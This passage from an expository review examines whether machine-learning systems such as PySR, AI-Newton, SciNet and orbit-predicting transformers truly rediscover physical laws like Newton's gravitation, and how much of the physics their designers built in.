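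The team then gave PySR 500 examples of the network's messages, together with the two masses, the displacement, its length and the four operations of arithmetic. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best score was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the displacement, an arrow of length r, so dividing it by r³ leaves a force that weakens as 1/r². This is Newton's law, and the value of G was also close to the true one. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network did, although PySR had fitted it only to the network's output. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the preference for simplicity, and it makes sense that a short formula could not reproduce the network's irregular errors.

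Finally, they replaced the small network in the model with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell to 1.6 per cent, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula should also hold at distances far outside the training data, where the network, with its tens of thousands of weights, is unreliable.

The team supplied a good deal of physics in advance:

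- Bodies act on one another in pairs, and the forces on a body add up.
- Force equals mass times acceleration (Newton's second law), and the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite (his third).
- Each body has a single number that never changes, and the force depends on no other property of the body.
- Only relative positions matter. Random rotations of the training data also pushed the network towards treating all directions alike.
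- The network handles distances and forces through their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale an inverse-square law is a straight line, which is easy to learn.
- Short formulas built from the four operations are preferable to long ones.

### A program that defines its own concepts

Lemos and colleagues fixed the role of mass before training. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a system that would define such concepts itself. The system works on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and celestial bodies, ranging from one ball moving freely to four balls joined by four springs. The researchers solved the equations of motion for each experiment and added normally distributed random errors to the results. The system receives the objects, the geometry, the experimental settings and readings of position, spring length and time, but no masses, energies or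 forces.

AI-Newton keeps its results in a knowledge base with layers for symbols, concepts and laws. It can define a concept by a formula. Velocity, for example, is

C₀₁ := for every ball i, dx[i]/dt

The system can also define a concept by a measuring procedure. To measure the mass of a ball, it hangs the ball from a particular spring and records how far the spring stretches. The spring and the Earth's gravity are the same every time, so the stretch is proportional to the mass. The knowledge base includes the procedure, so the system can measure the mass of any ball that appears in another experiment.

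AI-Newton can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists would call this inertial mass, the resistance to acceleration, as distinct from gravitational mass, which determines how far a hanging ball stretches the spring. The system detects that the two measurements agree and keeps only one definition.

In each round, the system picks an experiment and a few concepts, then searches the experiment's data for relations among those concepts. It then uses algebra to remove redundant laws. If some quantity stays constant throughout an experiment, the system makes it a new concept and tries it in other experiments. A law that also holds in several other experiments becomes a general law.

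When a general law fails in a new experiment, the system tries to repair it by adding a simple term. In collisions between elastic balls, the total kinetic energy is the same before and after. With a spring involved, the total changes, but adding a term that depends on the spring's stretch, its elastic potential energy, makes it constant again. Similar terms for gravity near the ground and between celestial bodies complete the law of conservation of energy. Repairing laws this way is riskier outside a simulation. Clairaut, for example, added a term to Newton's law to explain the Moon's motion, but the term turned out to be unnecessary.

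Across ten test runs of up to 1,200 rounds each, AI-Newton produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. They included conservation of energy, the law of gravitation and Newton's second law, which came out in the form

mᵢaᵢ + ∇ᵢV = 0

V is the potential energy and ∇ᵢV is its slope at ball i, so the force is the slope with its sign reversed. This equation covers cases whose specific equations are much longer. For a ball attached to a spring on an incline, the specific equation combines the direction of the incline, the position of the ball and the stretch of the spring in a complicated expression with many fractions. A direct search would be unlikely to find it, but AI-Newton can derive it from the general law. In slides for a talk, Li (2026), who helped to build the system, similarly contrasted the parabola of a thrown apple, which describes one experiment, with the laws of motion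 and gravitation, which describe many.

A theory with ninety concepts and fifty laws is still much longer than Newton's. The system also labels its concepts with codes, so it takes a physicist to recognize that one is velocity and another is energy.

### How much physics the designers supplied

A common objection to such work is that the programs rediscover physics because their designers have given them the right variables and structure. Schmidt and Lipson claimed that Eureqa had found its laws "without any prior knowledge about physics". In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, Hillar and Sommer (2012) proved that, for systems with more than two variables, Eureqa's published rule for scoring candidate formulas gives every formula the same score, so it could not have guided the search.

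They then worked out what rule the program had probably used. For a position x and its speed y, one version favours formulas f that satisfy

ẏ ∂f/∂y + y ∂f/∂x = 0

where ẏ is the acceleration. If x and y are the only variables, this just requires f to stay constant as the system moves, which is a much weaker assumption than Newton's laws. In a system with several positions and speeds, however, the rule applies the condition to one position and its speed alone. The system's energy satisfies it because of Hamilton's equations, which restate Newtonian mechanics in terms of energy, but other constant quantities, such as total momentum, generally don't. With the sign reversed, the rule can amount to Newton's second law. Hillar and Sommer were reconstructing a method from its published description, and *Science* rejected their comment. But their proof about the published rule takes only a few lines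 of algebra, and their reconstruction would explain why Eureqa found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian, a related function from which one can derive the equations of motion.

Designers can also solve much of the problem themselves when they choose the variables. Li, Ji and Zhang (2022), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used a neural network and symbolic regression to recover Kepler's first two laws from Tycho's observations of Mars. Their inputs were Mars's distance and direction from the Sun, neither of which Tycho could observe. Kepler had calculated them from sightings made on a moving Earth, which was a large part of his achievement. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) cites an even clearer case, in which AI Feynman recovered the equation of Mars's orbit from the Rudolphine Tables, which Kepler had computed from his own ellipses. The paper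 concludes that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates.

The objection also applies to Lemos and colleagues. Once a designer has assumed the second and third laws of motion and forces between pairs of bodies, the designer only has to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. That was the easier part in the 1680s. Others could infer the inverse-square law, but only Newton worked out a mechanics in which every body attracts every other.

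AI-Newton relies less on people to choose its variables, because it constructs mass and energy for itself. But its designers built in the assumption that an object can have a fixed property, which can be measured in one experiment and used in another. They also gave it experiments much like those in a physics course, where a ball on a spring comes before a chain of balls on a slope. Fang and colleagues partly tested how much this help mattered by removing some experiments at random. The system still found the important laws, though the time it needed varied.

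Lemos and colleagues reply that nobody can discover a theory without assumptions, since even writing an equation of motion requires concepts of space and time. This is true of any learner, human or machine, because infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of data, and choosing between them requires something besides the data. Newton also started from his laws of motion, so it seems fair to give F = ma to a program searching for the law of gravitation.

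Kepler and Newton also relied on assumptions, but they had to choose them without knowing the answer. Some of their choices failed, such as Kepler's circle and Newton's treatment of fluid resistance. The designers of these programs knew which law they wanted and could change the coordinates, the scales or the scoring rule until it appeared. Even an honest researcher will tend to stop adjusting once the right answer comes out. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their method worked only because of the assumptions they built in, and present it as a tool for scientists who already know their subject.

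The critics have shown that some claims to have started from scratch are wrong, but not that the search itself contributes nothing. Lemos and colleagues did not give their model the masses of the planets and moons, yet it recovered them to within 1.6 per cent on average. PySR also found the right formula among more than 100 million candidates.

But testing a program on a known law cannot show whether it would succeed when its designers do not know what to build in, or whether people could learn a new theory from its output. Every physicist who reads F = GMm/r² already knows how to use it. Han writes for Peking University's news service that the AI-Newton team is now testing whether the system can uncover quantum theories. That will be harder, but the designers can look up those theories too.

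## Networks forced to describe a system with few variables

Symbolic regression needs someone to supply the variables, and choosing them can take most of the effort. Researchers have tried to make networks find the variables by building in a bottleneck. An encoder reduces the observations to a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder predicts from those numbers alone. Suppose the observations are fifty positions of a ball rolling at constant speed, and the task is to predict where the ball will be later. The starting position and the speed are enough to do this, so a network with only two latent variables can predict perfectly if its encoder learns to extract those two numbers or something equivalent.

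### What the training objective charges for

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network of this kind called SciNet. Its decoder also receives a question, such as the time for which it should predict the ball's position. For most of their tests, training lowered the sum of a prediction error and a penalty on the latent variables. Leaving out constants, the sum is

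C = (a − â)² + (β/2) Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ²)

The first term is the squared error, where a is the correct answer and â the network's. The second is a penalty on the information the encoder passes to the decoder. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The penalty is smallest when μᵢ is 0 and σᵢ is 1 for every observation, in which case the decoder receives pure noise. To pass on any information, the encoder has to move the mean with the observation and shrink the spread, and both raise the penalty. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the squared error. A latent variable ends up as noise if it reduces the error by less than it adds to the weighted penalty.

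The penalty is roughly the number of bits that pass through the bottleneck for each observation. If the mean typically varies by about 1 and the spread is 0.1, a latent variable carries about 3.3 bits, and halving the spread adds one more. The penalty resembles description length, but it leaves out the bits needed to state the theory because it doesn't count the weights of the encoder and decoder. One version of SciNet, for example, had a single latent variable but about 17,000 weights in its decoder.

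The penalty also favours latent variables that vary independently of one another, on the assumption that separate physical quantities do so in the data. In one test, SciNet had three latent variables and received fifty positions of a damped pendulum as input. After training, one variable followed the damping, another followed the spring constant (which sets the frequency), and the third stayed nearly constant. Predictions were off by less than 2 per cent of the pendulum's amplitude. In another test, with no penalty, SciNet's single latent variable came to track the total angular momentum of two colliding bodies.

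Iten and colleagues simulated the pendulum data and could vary the damping and spring constant separately. Astronomers cannot do that with planets, and the paper leaves the case of correlated quantities to future work.

### Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth

For their astronomical test, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet two angles, the directions of the Sun and of Mars against the stars as seen from the Earth. The network had to predict the same two angles for each of the next 20 weeks, and later in training for the next 50. Because of Mars's backward loops, adding a fixed amount to its angle each week would not work. Yet the researchers allowed the network only two latent variables and required each of them to change by a fixed amount b every week:

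r(next week) = r(this week) + b

Training chose the values of b. Angles measured from the Sun meet this requirement if the orbits are circular, since the Earth then advances by a constant 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by 3.7. After training, the two latent variables were linear combinations of these Sun-centred angles, although the data contained only angles seen from the Earth. The predictions were typically off by less than 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees.

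Iten and colleagues write that SciNet found its variables "without having been given any prior information about the specific physical systems". That is true of the angles, but the designers chose the number of latent variables and required them to change by a constant step, which is close to the ancient astronomers' demand for uniform circular motion. They also simulated the observations from circular orbits at constant speed, which guaranteed that a description with constant steps existed. The real Mars runs up to 10 degrees ahead of or behind uniform motion. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) kept the same set-up but relaxed the constant step, requiring only that the latent variables follow some differential equation. The network again arrived at linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles.

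The paper compares the result to Copernicus's conclusion that the Sun is at the centre. This overstates the result, because an Earth-centred model with one epicycle uses the same two angles. In that model, the centre of Mars's epicycle goes round the Earth at the rate Mars actually goes round the Sun, and the line from that centre to Mars always points in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the Sun. For circular orbits, SciNet's two variables can therefore be interpreted equally well in Ptolemy's terms or Copernicus's. Copernicus also put the planets' orbits on a common scale, but data on a single planet cannot show this.

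### Why few variables need not be meaningful ones

SciNet produced combinations of the two angles instead of the angles themselves because nothing in its training favoured the angles. Suppose an encoder E and a decoder D predict well. Take any invertible function g, meaning one that another function g⁻¹ can undo. Let a new encoder apply g to the output of E, and let a new decoder apply g⁻¹ before D. For any observation x, the new network's prediction is

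D(g⁻¹(g(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

which is the same as the old one. Prediction error therefore cannot distinguish a sensible set of latent variables from any invertible remix of it. Other requirements can narrow the choice. The constant step excludes most remixes of the two planetary angles, but not their sum and difference, which advance by 10.6 and 3.2 degrees a week. A 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues, which Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, cite, is that no method can separate a system's underlying factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about the models and the data.

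A remix keeps the number of variables the same but can spoil the theory. A frictionless pendulum with angle θ and angular speed ω obeys

dθ/dt = ω  and  dω/dt = −k sin θ

where k depends on gravity and the pendulum's length. Now describe the same pendulum by p = θ + ω and q = θ − ω, treating all of these as plain numbers. The equations become

dp/dt = (p − q)/2 − k sin((p + q)/2)

dq/dt = (p − q)/2 + k sin((p + q)/2)

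The two variables still give exact predictions, but the equations are longer, and no one would think to measure p or q. A more complicated g would make the equations much worse. A search for a compact theory has to account for the length of the law as well as the number of variables, but SciNet's objective accounts only for what passes through the bottleneck. Iten and colleagues suggest using symbolic regression afterwards to turn the encoder and decoder into formulas.

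### Variables from video

SciNet's designers still decided what to measure. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead started from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame consists of 49,152 colour values, while a swinging pendulum can be described by just two numbers, its angle and angular speed.

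Chen and colleagues first estimate how many variables a system needs and then look for a set of that size. A network learns to predict the next two frames from the previous two through a fairly wide bottleneck, so every pair of frames gives one point in the space of latent variables. The program then counts each point's neighbours within a small distance and estimates the number of variables from how that count grows with the distance. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the points lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. A second network compresses the latent variables to the estimated number, because training failed when the first bottleneck was that narrow.

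The estimates were correct for the systems whose number of variables is known: two for a single pendulum, four for a double pendulum and six for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. The team had rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, an assumption that is sensible for pendulums but harder to justify for a flame.

Using few variables also made long predictions more stable. When the program repeatedly fed its predicted frames back in as input, networks with wide bottlenecks soon produced blurred images of the double pendulums or an empty background. With four or six variables, the pendulums stayed recognizable for longer, although each step was less accurate.

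To find out what the variables meant, the researchers trained another small network to calculate known quantities from them, using labels for 30 per cent of the data. It recovered the single pendulum's angle to about 6 degrees and the double pendulum's two angles to about 10. The double pendulum's four latent variables therefore jointly contain much of the information in the four textbook variables. But none of them has to be an angle or a speed, and extracting the angles took a nonlinear network trained on correct labels, which nobody has for a flame. The researchers point out that sets of state variables are not unique, and *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) builds on their method and also aims to find variables that "provide interpretative value to humans".

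### Extra variables for a simpler law

Boyuan Chen later moved to Duke University, where his group put the constraint on the law. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, required the latent variables z to obey

dz/dt = Gz

where G is a fixed table of numbers. Equations of this linear kind are easy to analyse, because every solution is a sum of parts that each grow, decay or oscillate at a fixed rate. The mathematician Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that a change of coordinates can make a nonlinear system linear, but the new description may need infinitely many variables. The Duke group looked for approximate versions with only a few. The work appeared in the journal *npj Complexity* in December 2025, as SciTechDaily reported.

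The encoder takes in a short stretch of past measurements. Training penalizes errors in predicting the latent variables, errors in predicting the original measurements, and any part of the solution that would grow without limit. Without the penalty on errors in predicting the original measurements, an encoder could make the latent variables perfectly predictable by always outputting zero.

| System | Original variables | Latent variables in the linear model | Earlier linear models |
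|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator, a mass with two resting places | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell | 4 | 3 | none given |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, when it repeats regularly | 40 | 14 | none given |

For the two oscillators, the linear model has more variables than the original description. The additional variables allow a simpler law, and this trade-off often helps a person who has to use it. In the Duffing oscillator, one part of the solution hardly changes over time, and its value depends on which of the two resting places the mass will end up in. Researchers can plot that value for every starting position and speed to map where the mass will settle, without simulating each case.

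SciTechDaily's description of the results as "straightforward, easy-to-understand rules" fits the equation for z, but z itself is the output of a deep network, and the paper gives no formula for it. Chen was more careful, telling the site that a compact linear model connects naturally to theories and methods that scientists already have. That seems right for people trained in those methods, although the paper reports no test of whether the models help them. The group chose the number of variables by training models of different sizes and comparing their errors. For a real double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the error hardly depended on the number of variables, so the comparison did not help the group choose.

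### Sorting particles into families

In the early 1960s, physicists sorted dozens of newly found particles into families using a scheme called the Eightfold Way, which led them to propose quarks. In *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI*, Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo (2025) tested whether standard statistical methods would find the same families. The study later appeared in the *Journal of High Energy Physics*. WAM, in *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), described it as a demonstration that AI can independently rediscover fundamental principles of particle physics.

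Principal component analysis and t-SNE reduce many measurements to a few without training an encoder and decoder. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the measurements in which the particles differ most, and t-SNE draws a two-dimensional map on which similar particles lie close together.

The most convincing result came from particle decays. The team made a table with a row for each particle and a column for each possible decay product, and entered a 1 wherever the particle yields that product, either directly or through later decays. The principal components separated baryons (the proton, the neutron and their heavier relatives) from mesons, and also from antibaryons when the table covered all known particles. This worked because a baryon's chain of decays always ends in a proton or neutron. Physicists express this regularity as the conservation of baryon number, a quantity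 the table did not include.

To look for particle families, the team drew the map from each particle's mass, spin and lifetime and had a program divide it into five clusters. The clusters largely matched two families of baryons, two of mesons and a group with the electron and neutrinos. But the four baryon and meson families have spins of 1/2, 3/2, 0 and 1, so spin alone nearly sorts them. Abdelhaq and colleagues anticipated this objection and included the electron and its relatives, which also have spin 1/2 but were not grouped with the baryons. Because their masses are very different from those of the baryons, the test shows only that the method uses mass as well as spin.

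The Eightfold Way grouped similar particles into families and also gave each family a fixed number of places. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used an empty place to predict a new particle, the omega-minus, which experimenters found in 1964. The data that Abdelhaq and colleagues used already include the omega-minus, and their clusters have no empty places that could be used to predict a missing particle. People also had to match the clusters to the known families. Abdelhaq and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the symmetry behind those families, and they leave the forces between particles to later work.

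### When experiments can tell two laws apart

A network can have the wrong law even when its variables are sensible and its predictions are perfect. Yuan and Liu give the example of a body that circles a fixed centre at distance r = 1 and speed 1. The pull towards the centre could be 1/r², as in gravity, or r, as with a spring. At r = 1, both laws give the acceleration of 1 that the orbit requires, so the body moves the same way under either law, and no recording of this orbit, however long or precise, can show which is true.

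A different experiment, releasing the body from rest at distance 2, can distinguish the two laws. The initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second, so after 0.4 units of time the predicted distances differ by 0.138. With a typical measurement error of 0.1, a single release would lead to the wrong choice about one time in four. Averaging ten releases reduces that to about 1.5 per cent.

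Yuan and Liu prove a general version. They measure the difference between two laws by averaging over a chosen range of conditions, including some that the experiments never reach. Suppose two laws differ by κ on this measure but give the same readings in every available experiment. Then no method can guarantee an average squared error below κ²/4, however much data it has. The best possible answer is a law halfway between the two, κ/2 away from each.

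Yuan and Liu also prove the converse. If, for every pair of different laws, some available experiment gives different readings, then enough measurements can recover the true law to any desired accuracy. The proof assumes that a finite list of candidate laws can approximate all the possible ones, and that small changes in the law make only small changes in the readings. Its method compares the average readings with those each candidate predicts and picks the closest candidate. They note that drawing up such a list may be computationally difficult.

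Applied to SciNet's planets, the theorem shows that two circular orbits reveal little about gravity. A spring-like pull would give every circular orbit the same period, so the different years of the Earth and Mars rule it out. But any law with the right strength at those two distances would fit, whatever its strength elsewhere. The theorem also takes the physical coordinates as given, which avoids the problem of remixed variables. It counts a law as recovered when a method outputs the right accelerations, so a black-box predictor could meet that standard even if nobody could write the law down.

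### Whether separately trained networks agree

If the data and a network's design determine a single theory, networks that start from different random weights should learn the same one. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) tested this by training many copies of a network called MASS on standard problems in mechanics. As the training data covered more physical systems, the copies tended to converge on the same theory, though they sometimes split into distinct groups. The starting weights strongly affected how training went and which theories rose or fell during it.

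On textbook problems, the networks arrived at one of two descriptions that physicists also use, either the Hamiltonian, which uses positions and momenta, or the Lagrangian, which uses positions and velocities. Both forms were built into MASS by its designers rather than discovered by the networks. For ordinary mechanical systems, physicists can translate one into the other, so two networks could learn different theories and still predict the same motions. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description still worked.

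## Transformers that predict orbits, with and without Newton's law

The designers of the networks described so far built in a bottleneck, a form of equation, or some of Newton's physics. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has none of these. It predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence from a stretch of earlier tokens called its context. If a transformer trained only to predict planets' next positions learned to rely on the law of gravitation, that would suggest that training for accurate prediction can lead to a theory without these built-in features. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

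### Ten million solar systems

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets on orbits shaped like those of known exoplanets. They recorded the x and y coordinates of every body weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest, until they had 1,000 positions per system. To turn coordinates into tokens, they divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units into 7,000 bins and used each coordinate's bin number as its token. Each position takes two tokens, so the training set contains 20 billion tokens. The transformer has 109 million weights.

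On systems outside the training set, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Most planets move only a little between observations, so a program that repeated each planet's last position would also score above 0.99. The transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's for the next position, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

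### Testing what a network relies on

Accurate predictions do not show how a network makes them. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. They call this test an inductive bias probe. It compares the network with a world model, which they define as a set of states and a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every sequence x.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives Vafa's illustration of a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". If there are five pads and the frog starts on the first, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second pad, so they lead to the same state.

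The team first trains a network to continue such sequences. They then label each pad 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences (a step known as fine-tuning) and record the label m(x) that it gives to each of many other sequences. After repeating this with 100 random labellings, they calculate two scores:

R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

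D-IB = probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The first score measures whether the network respects state, by giving the same answer whenever the frog is on the same pad. The second measures whether it distinguishes states. Both are needed because a network that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. The team rescales the scores so that 0 matches guessing and 1 is perfect.

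With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction for the frog's next call was always legal. An older kind of network, which updates a running summary as it reads, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the pieces on the board. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always predicted a legal move, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62, against 0.71 and 0.84 for the same design without that training. Learning to predict moves made the network worse at telling boards apart. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which a network doesn't need to distinguish to predict a legal move. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong but drew a board with the correct legal moves.

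For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the team used random linear functions of the state as labels and compared how far apart the transformer's outputs were. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five samples, five force laws

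Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer directly for the law of gravitation, by fine-tuning it to output the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the observations, and its estimates for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to look for a formula linking its outputs to the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. They did this for five random samples.

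| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. None of the five is a reliable description of what the network calculates, because PySR always returns its best candidate, and when no short formula fits, the best one is fairly arbitrary. The planets' masses never exceed a thousandth of the Sun's, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the second formula is practically a constant. The table is evidence that no single short law fits the network's outputs.

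As a control, the researchers used a simple program that looked up the two training cases with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from its outputs in all five samples. The control had the advantage of receiving the masses directly, whereas the transformer had to infer them from positions. A planet's mass barely affects the motion in these simulations, because the planets do not pull on one another and barely move the star. To compensate, the researchers included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so the transformer only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move visibly. The formula from that transformer was m₁/exp(r), which weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

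In a smaller test, the team gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the latter were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor, although such models can readily state Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

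### How tokens damaged the map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton: Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the network represents position. It stores a list of 768 initially random numbers for each bin. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their initial lists are as unrelated as those of bins 1 and 7,000. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits during training.

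To see how well it had done so, the team used a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers gives some known quantity. If Eₖ is the list for bin k and xₖ is the bin's true coordinate, the probe finds the weights t that minimise

Σₖ (Eₖ·t − xₖ)²

For the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best weights gave an R² of only about 0.86. In the network's own lists of numbers, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

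In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helps more than anything else, but bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

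Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" because a network that cannot compute distances cannot compute forces. That seems too strong. The transformer predicted planets' positions very accurately, so it must have represented them somehow, and a linear probe can miss a nonlinear representation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Rounding positions to bins also hides small accelerations. The Sun's pull shifts the Earth's next weekly position by about 0.0145 astronomical units, roughly the width of one bin, from where a straight line through the last two positions would put it. For Saturn the shift is about a ninetieth of a bin. A network therefore cannot measure Saturn's acceleration from a few neighbouring weekly positions and has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit.

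### Adding noise to the past

Feeding in coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids both problems. Vafa and colleagues had tried this but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs. They gave a transformer the first 50 positions of an orbit and had it generate the next 50. Its early errors were small, but its predictions often ended with the planet in the Sun or flying off into space.

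Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer exact:

L = Σᵢ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²

Here f is the network, each ε is a random displacement and σ sets its size. The network learns to predict the right position from slightly wrong ones, which it will have to work with later. For orbits with average distances of 0.5 to 2 units from the star, a moderate σ of 0.1 gave the most accurate predictions. With the best noise level, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens with the best choice of bins, at every training set size. Without noise, tokens could work better on large training sets, which fits the earlier finding.

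### Two past positions or a hundred

Better coordinates did not lead the network to learn Newton's law. When given 100 past positions, it predicted well, but linear probes could recover the force on the planet only approximately. Liu and colleagues then gave the network fewer past positions. They also probed for the lengths of the elliptical orbit's two axes and for a vector giving its orientation and elongation.

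| Past positions in the context | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The paper calls the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. As the context grew through intermediate lengths, the probes detected the ellipse more clearly and the forces less clearly.

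Two positions are enough for Newton's law because of how it determines motion. For a short time step Δt,

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) − Δt² × GM r(now)/|r(now)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. Earlier positions contribute nothing if the two most recent are exact.

When recorded positions are slightly wrong, a longer record makes predictions much more accurate. Suppose a body moves in a straight line at constant speed, and each recorded coordinate has an independent error of typical size σ. A line through the last two positions, extended 50 steps, misses by about 71σ. A line fitted to the last 100 positions and extended just as far misses by about 0.36σ. Liu and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, saying that fitting a whole ellipse is more robust to noise than calculating forces from neighbouring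 points.

This advantage comes from using more data, however, which is also possible with Newton's law. An astronomer can use a hundred observations to estimate a planet's position and velocity, then calculate forward with the law. For one planet and one star, the result is the same ellipse, so the experiment does not show that Kepler's laws predict better than Newton's. It shows that a network with a long record can predict well by fitting ellipses, and that training on prediction error does not favor any other method.

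### What the remedy assumes

Limiting the context to two positions builds into the network the important fact that the law is second-order, meaning that current position and velocity determine what happens next. Many natural philosophers before Galileo believed that forces determine a body's velocity, in which case one position would be enough. Choosing the context length that gave the best predictions would not have led to two positions either, since that length was 100.

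The remedy also relies on every star in these simulations having the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies, so two positions do not determine the third, and a network needs at least one more position to infer how strongly the star pulls. In his post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu advises against a hard limit on context because tasks such as generating video need a long memory. He suggests restricting only some parts of a transformer to the immediate past.

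The probes have limits too. One can rearrange the equation above to get the star's pull from three successive positions:

pull ≈ [r(next) − 2r(now) + r(previous)]/Δt²

If a network stores those three positions in linear form, a linear probe will find the force approximately, even if the network never uses it. That may partly account for the R² of 0.9 in the ellipse-fitting network. Vafa and colleagues had similarly objected that many quantities may be readable from a network and a probe cannot show which ones the network uses. Probing also requires someone to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues looked for an inverse-square force because Newton had already found it, and they note that their network does not output an equation.

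### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that Vafa and colleagues' test destroyed what it was supposed to measure. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a poor result may be due to the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained weights fixed and applied a linear probe to a layer near the end of the network. On 50 out-of-distribution tests, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the force calculation.

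The team also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Most of the changes were in the later layers, where speed and distance became harder to read off. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, but it fits the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe the data behind those formulas as including a range of star masses.

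Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On simulations of an exploding star, which the networks predicted badly, a linear probe found almost nothing, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had evidently learned the answer during fine-tuning.

The criticism of fine-tuning is persuasive, but a correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence for Newton's law in particular. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 10 units, 1/r and 1/r² correlate at about 0.96, so a network that had learned the wrong law could score just as well. When Internò and colleagues ran PySR on the probe's estimates, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a set of nested sines. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, where the correlation was about 0.4, and on Uranus, where the force was off by about 70 per cent.

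Both studies may be right, since a network can contain information about forces without using that information to learn a new task. Neither study found a compact theory in the network.

### Training data that would reward Newton's law

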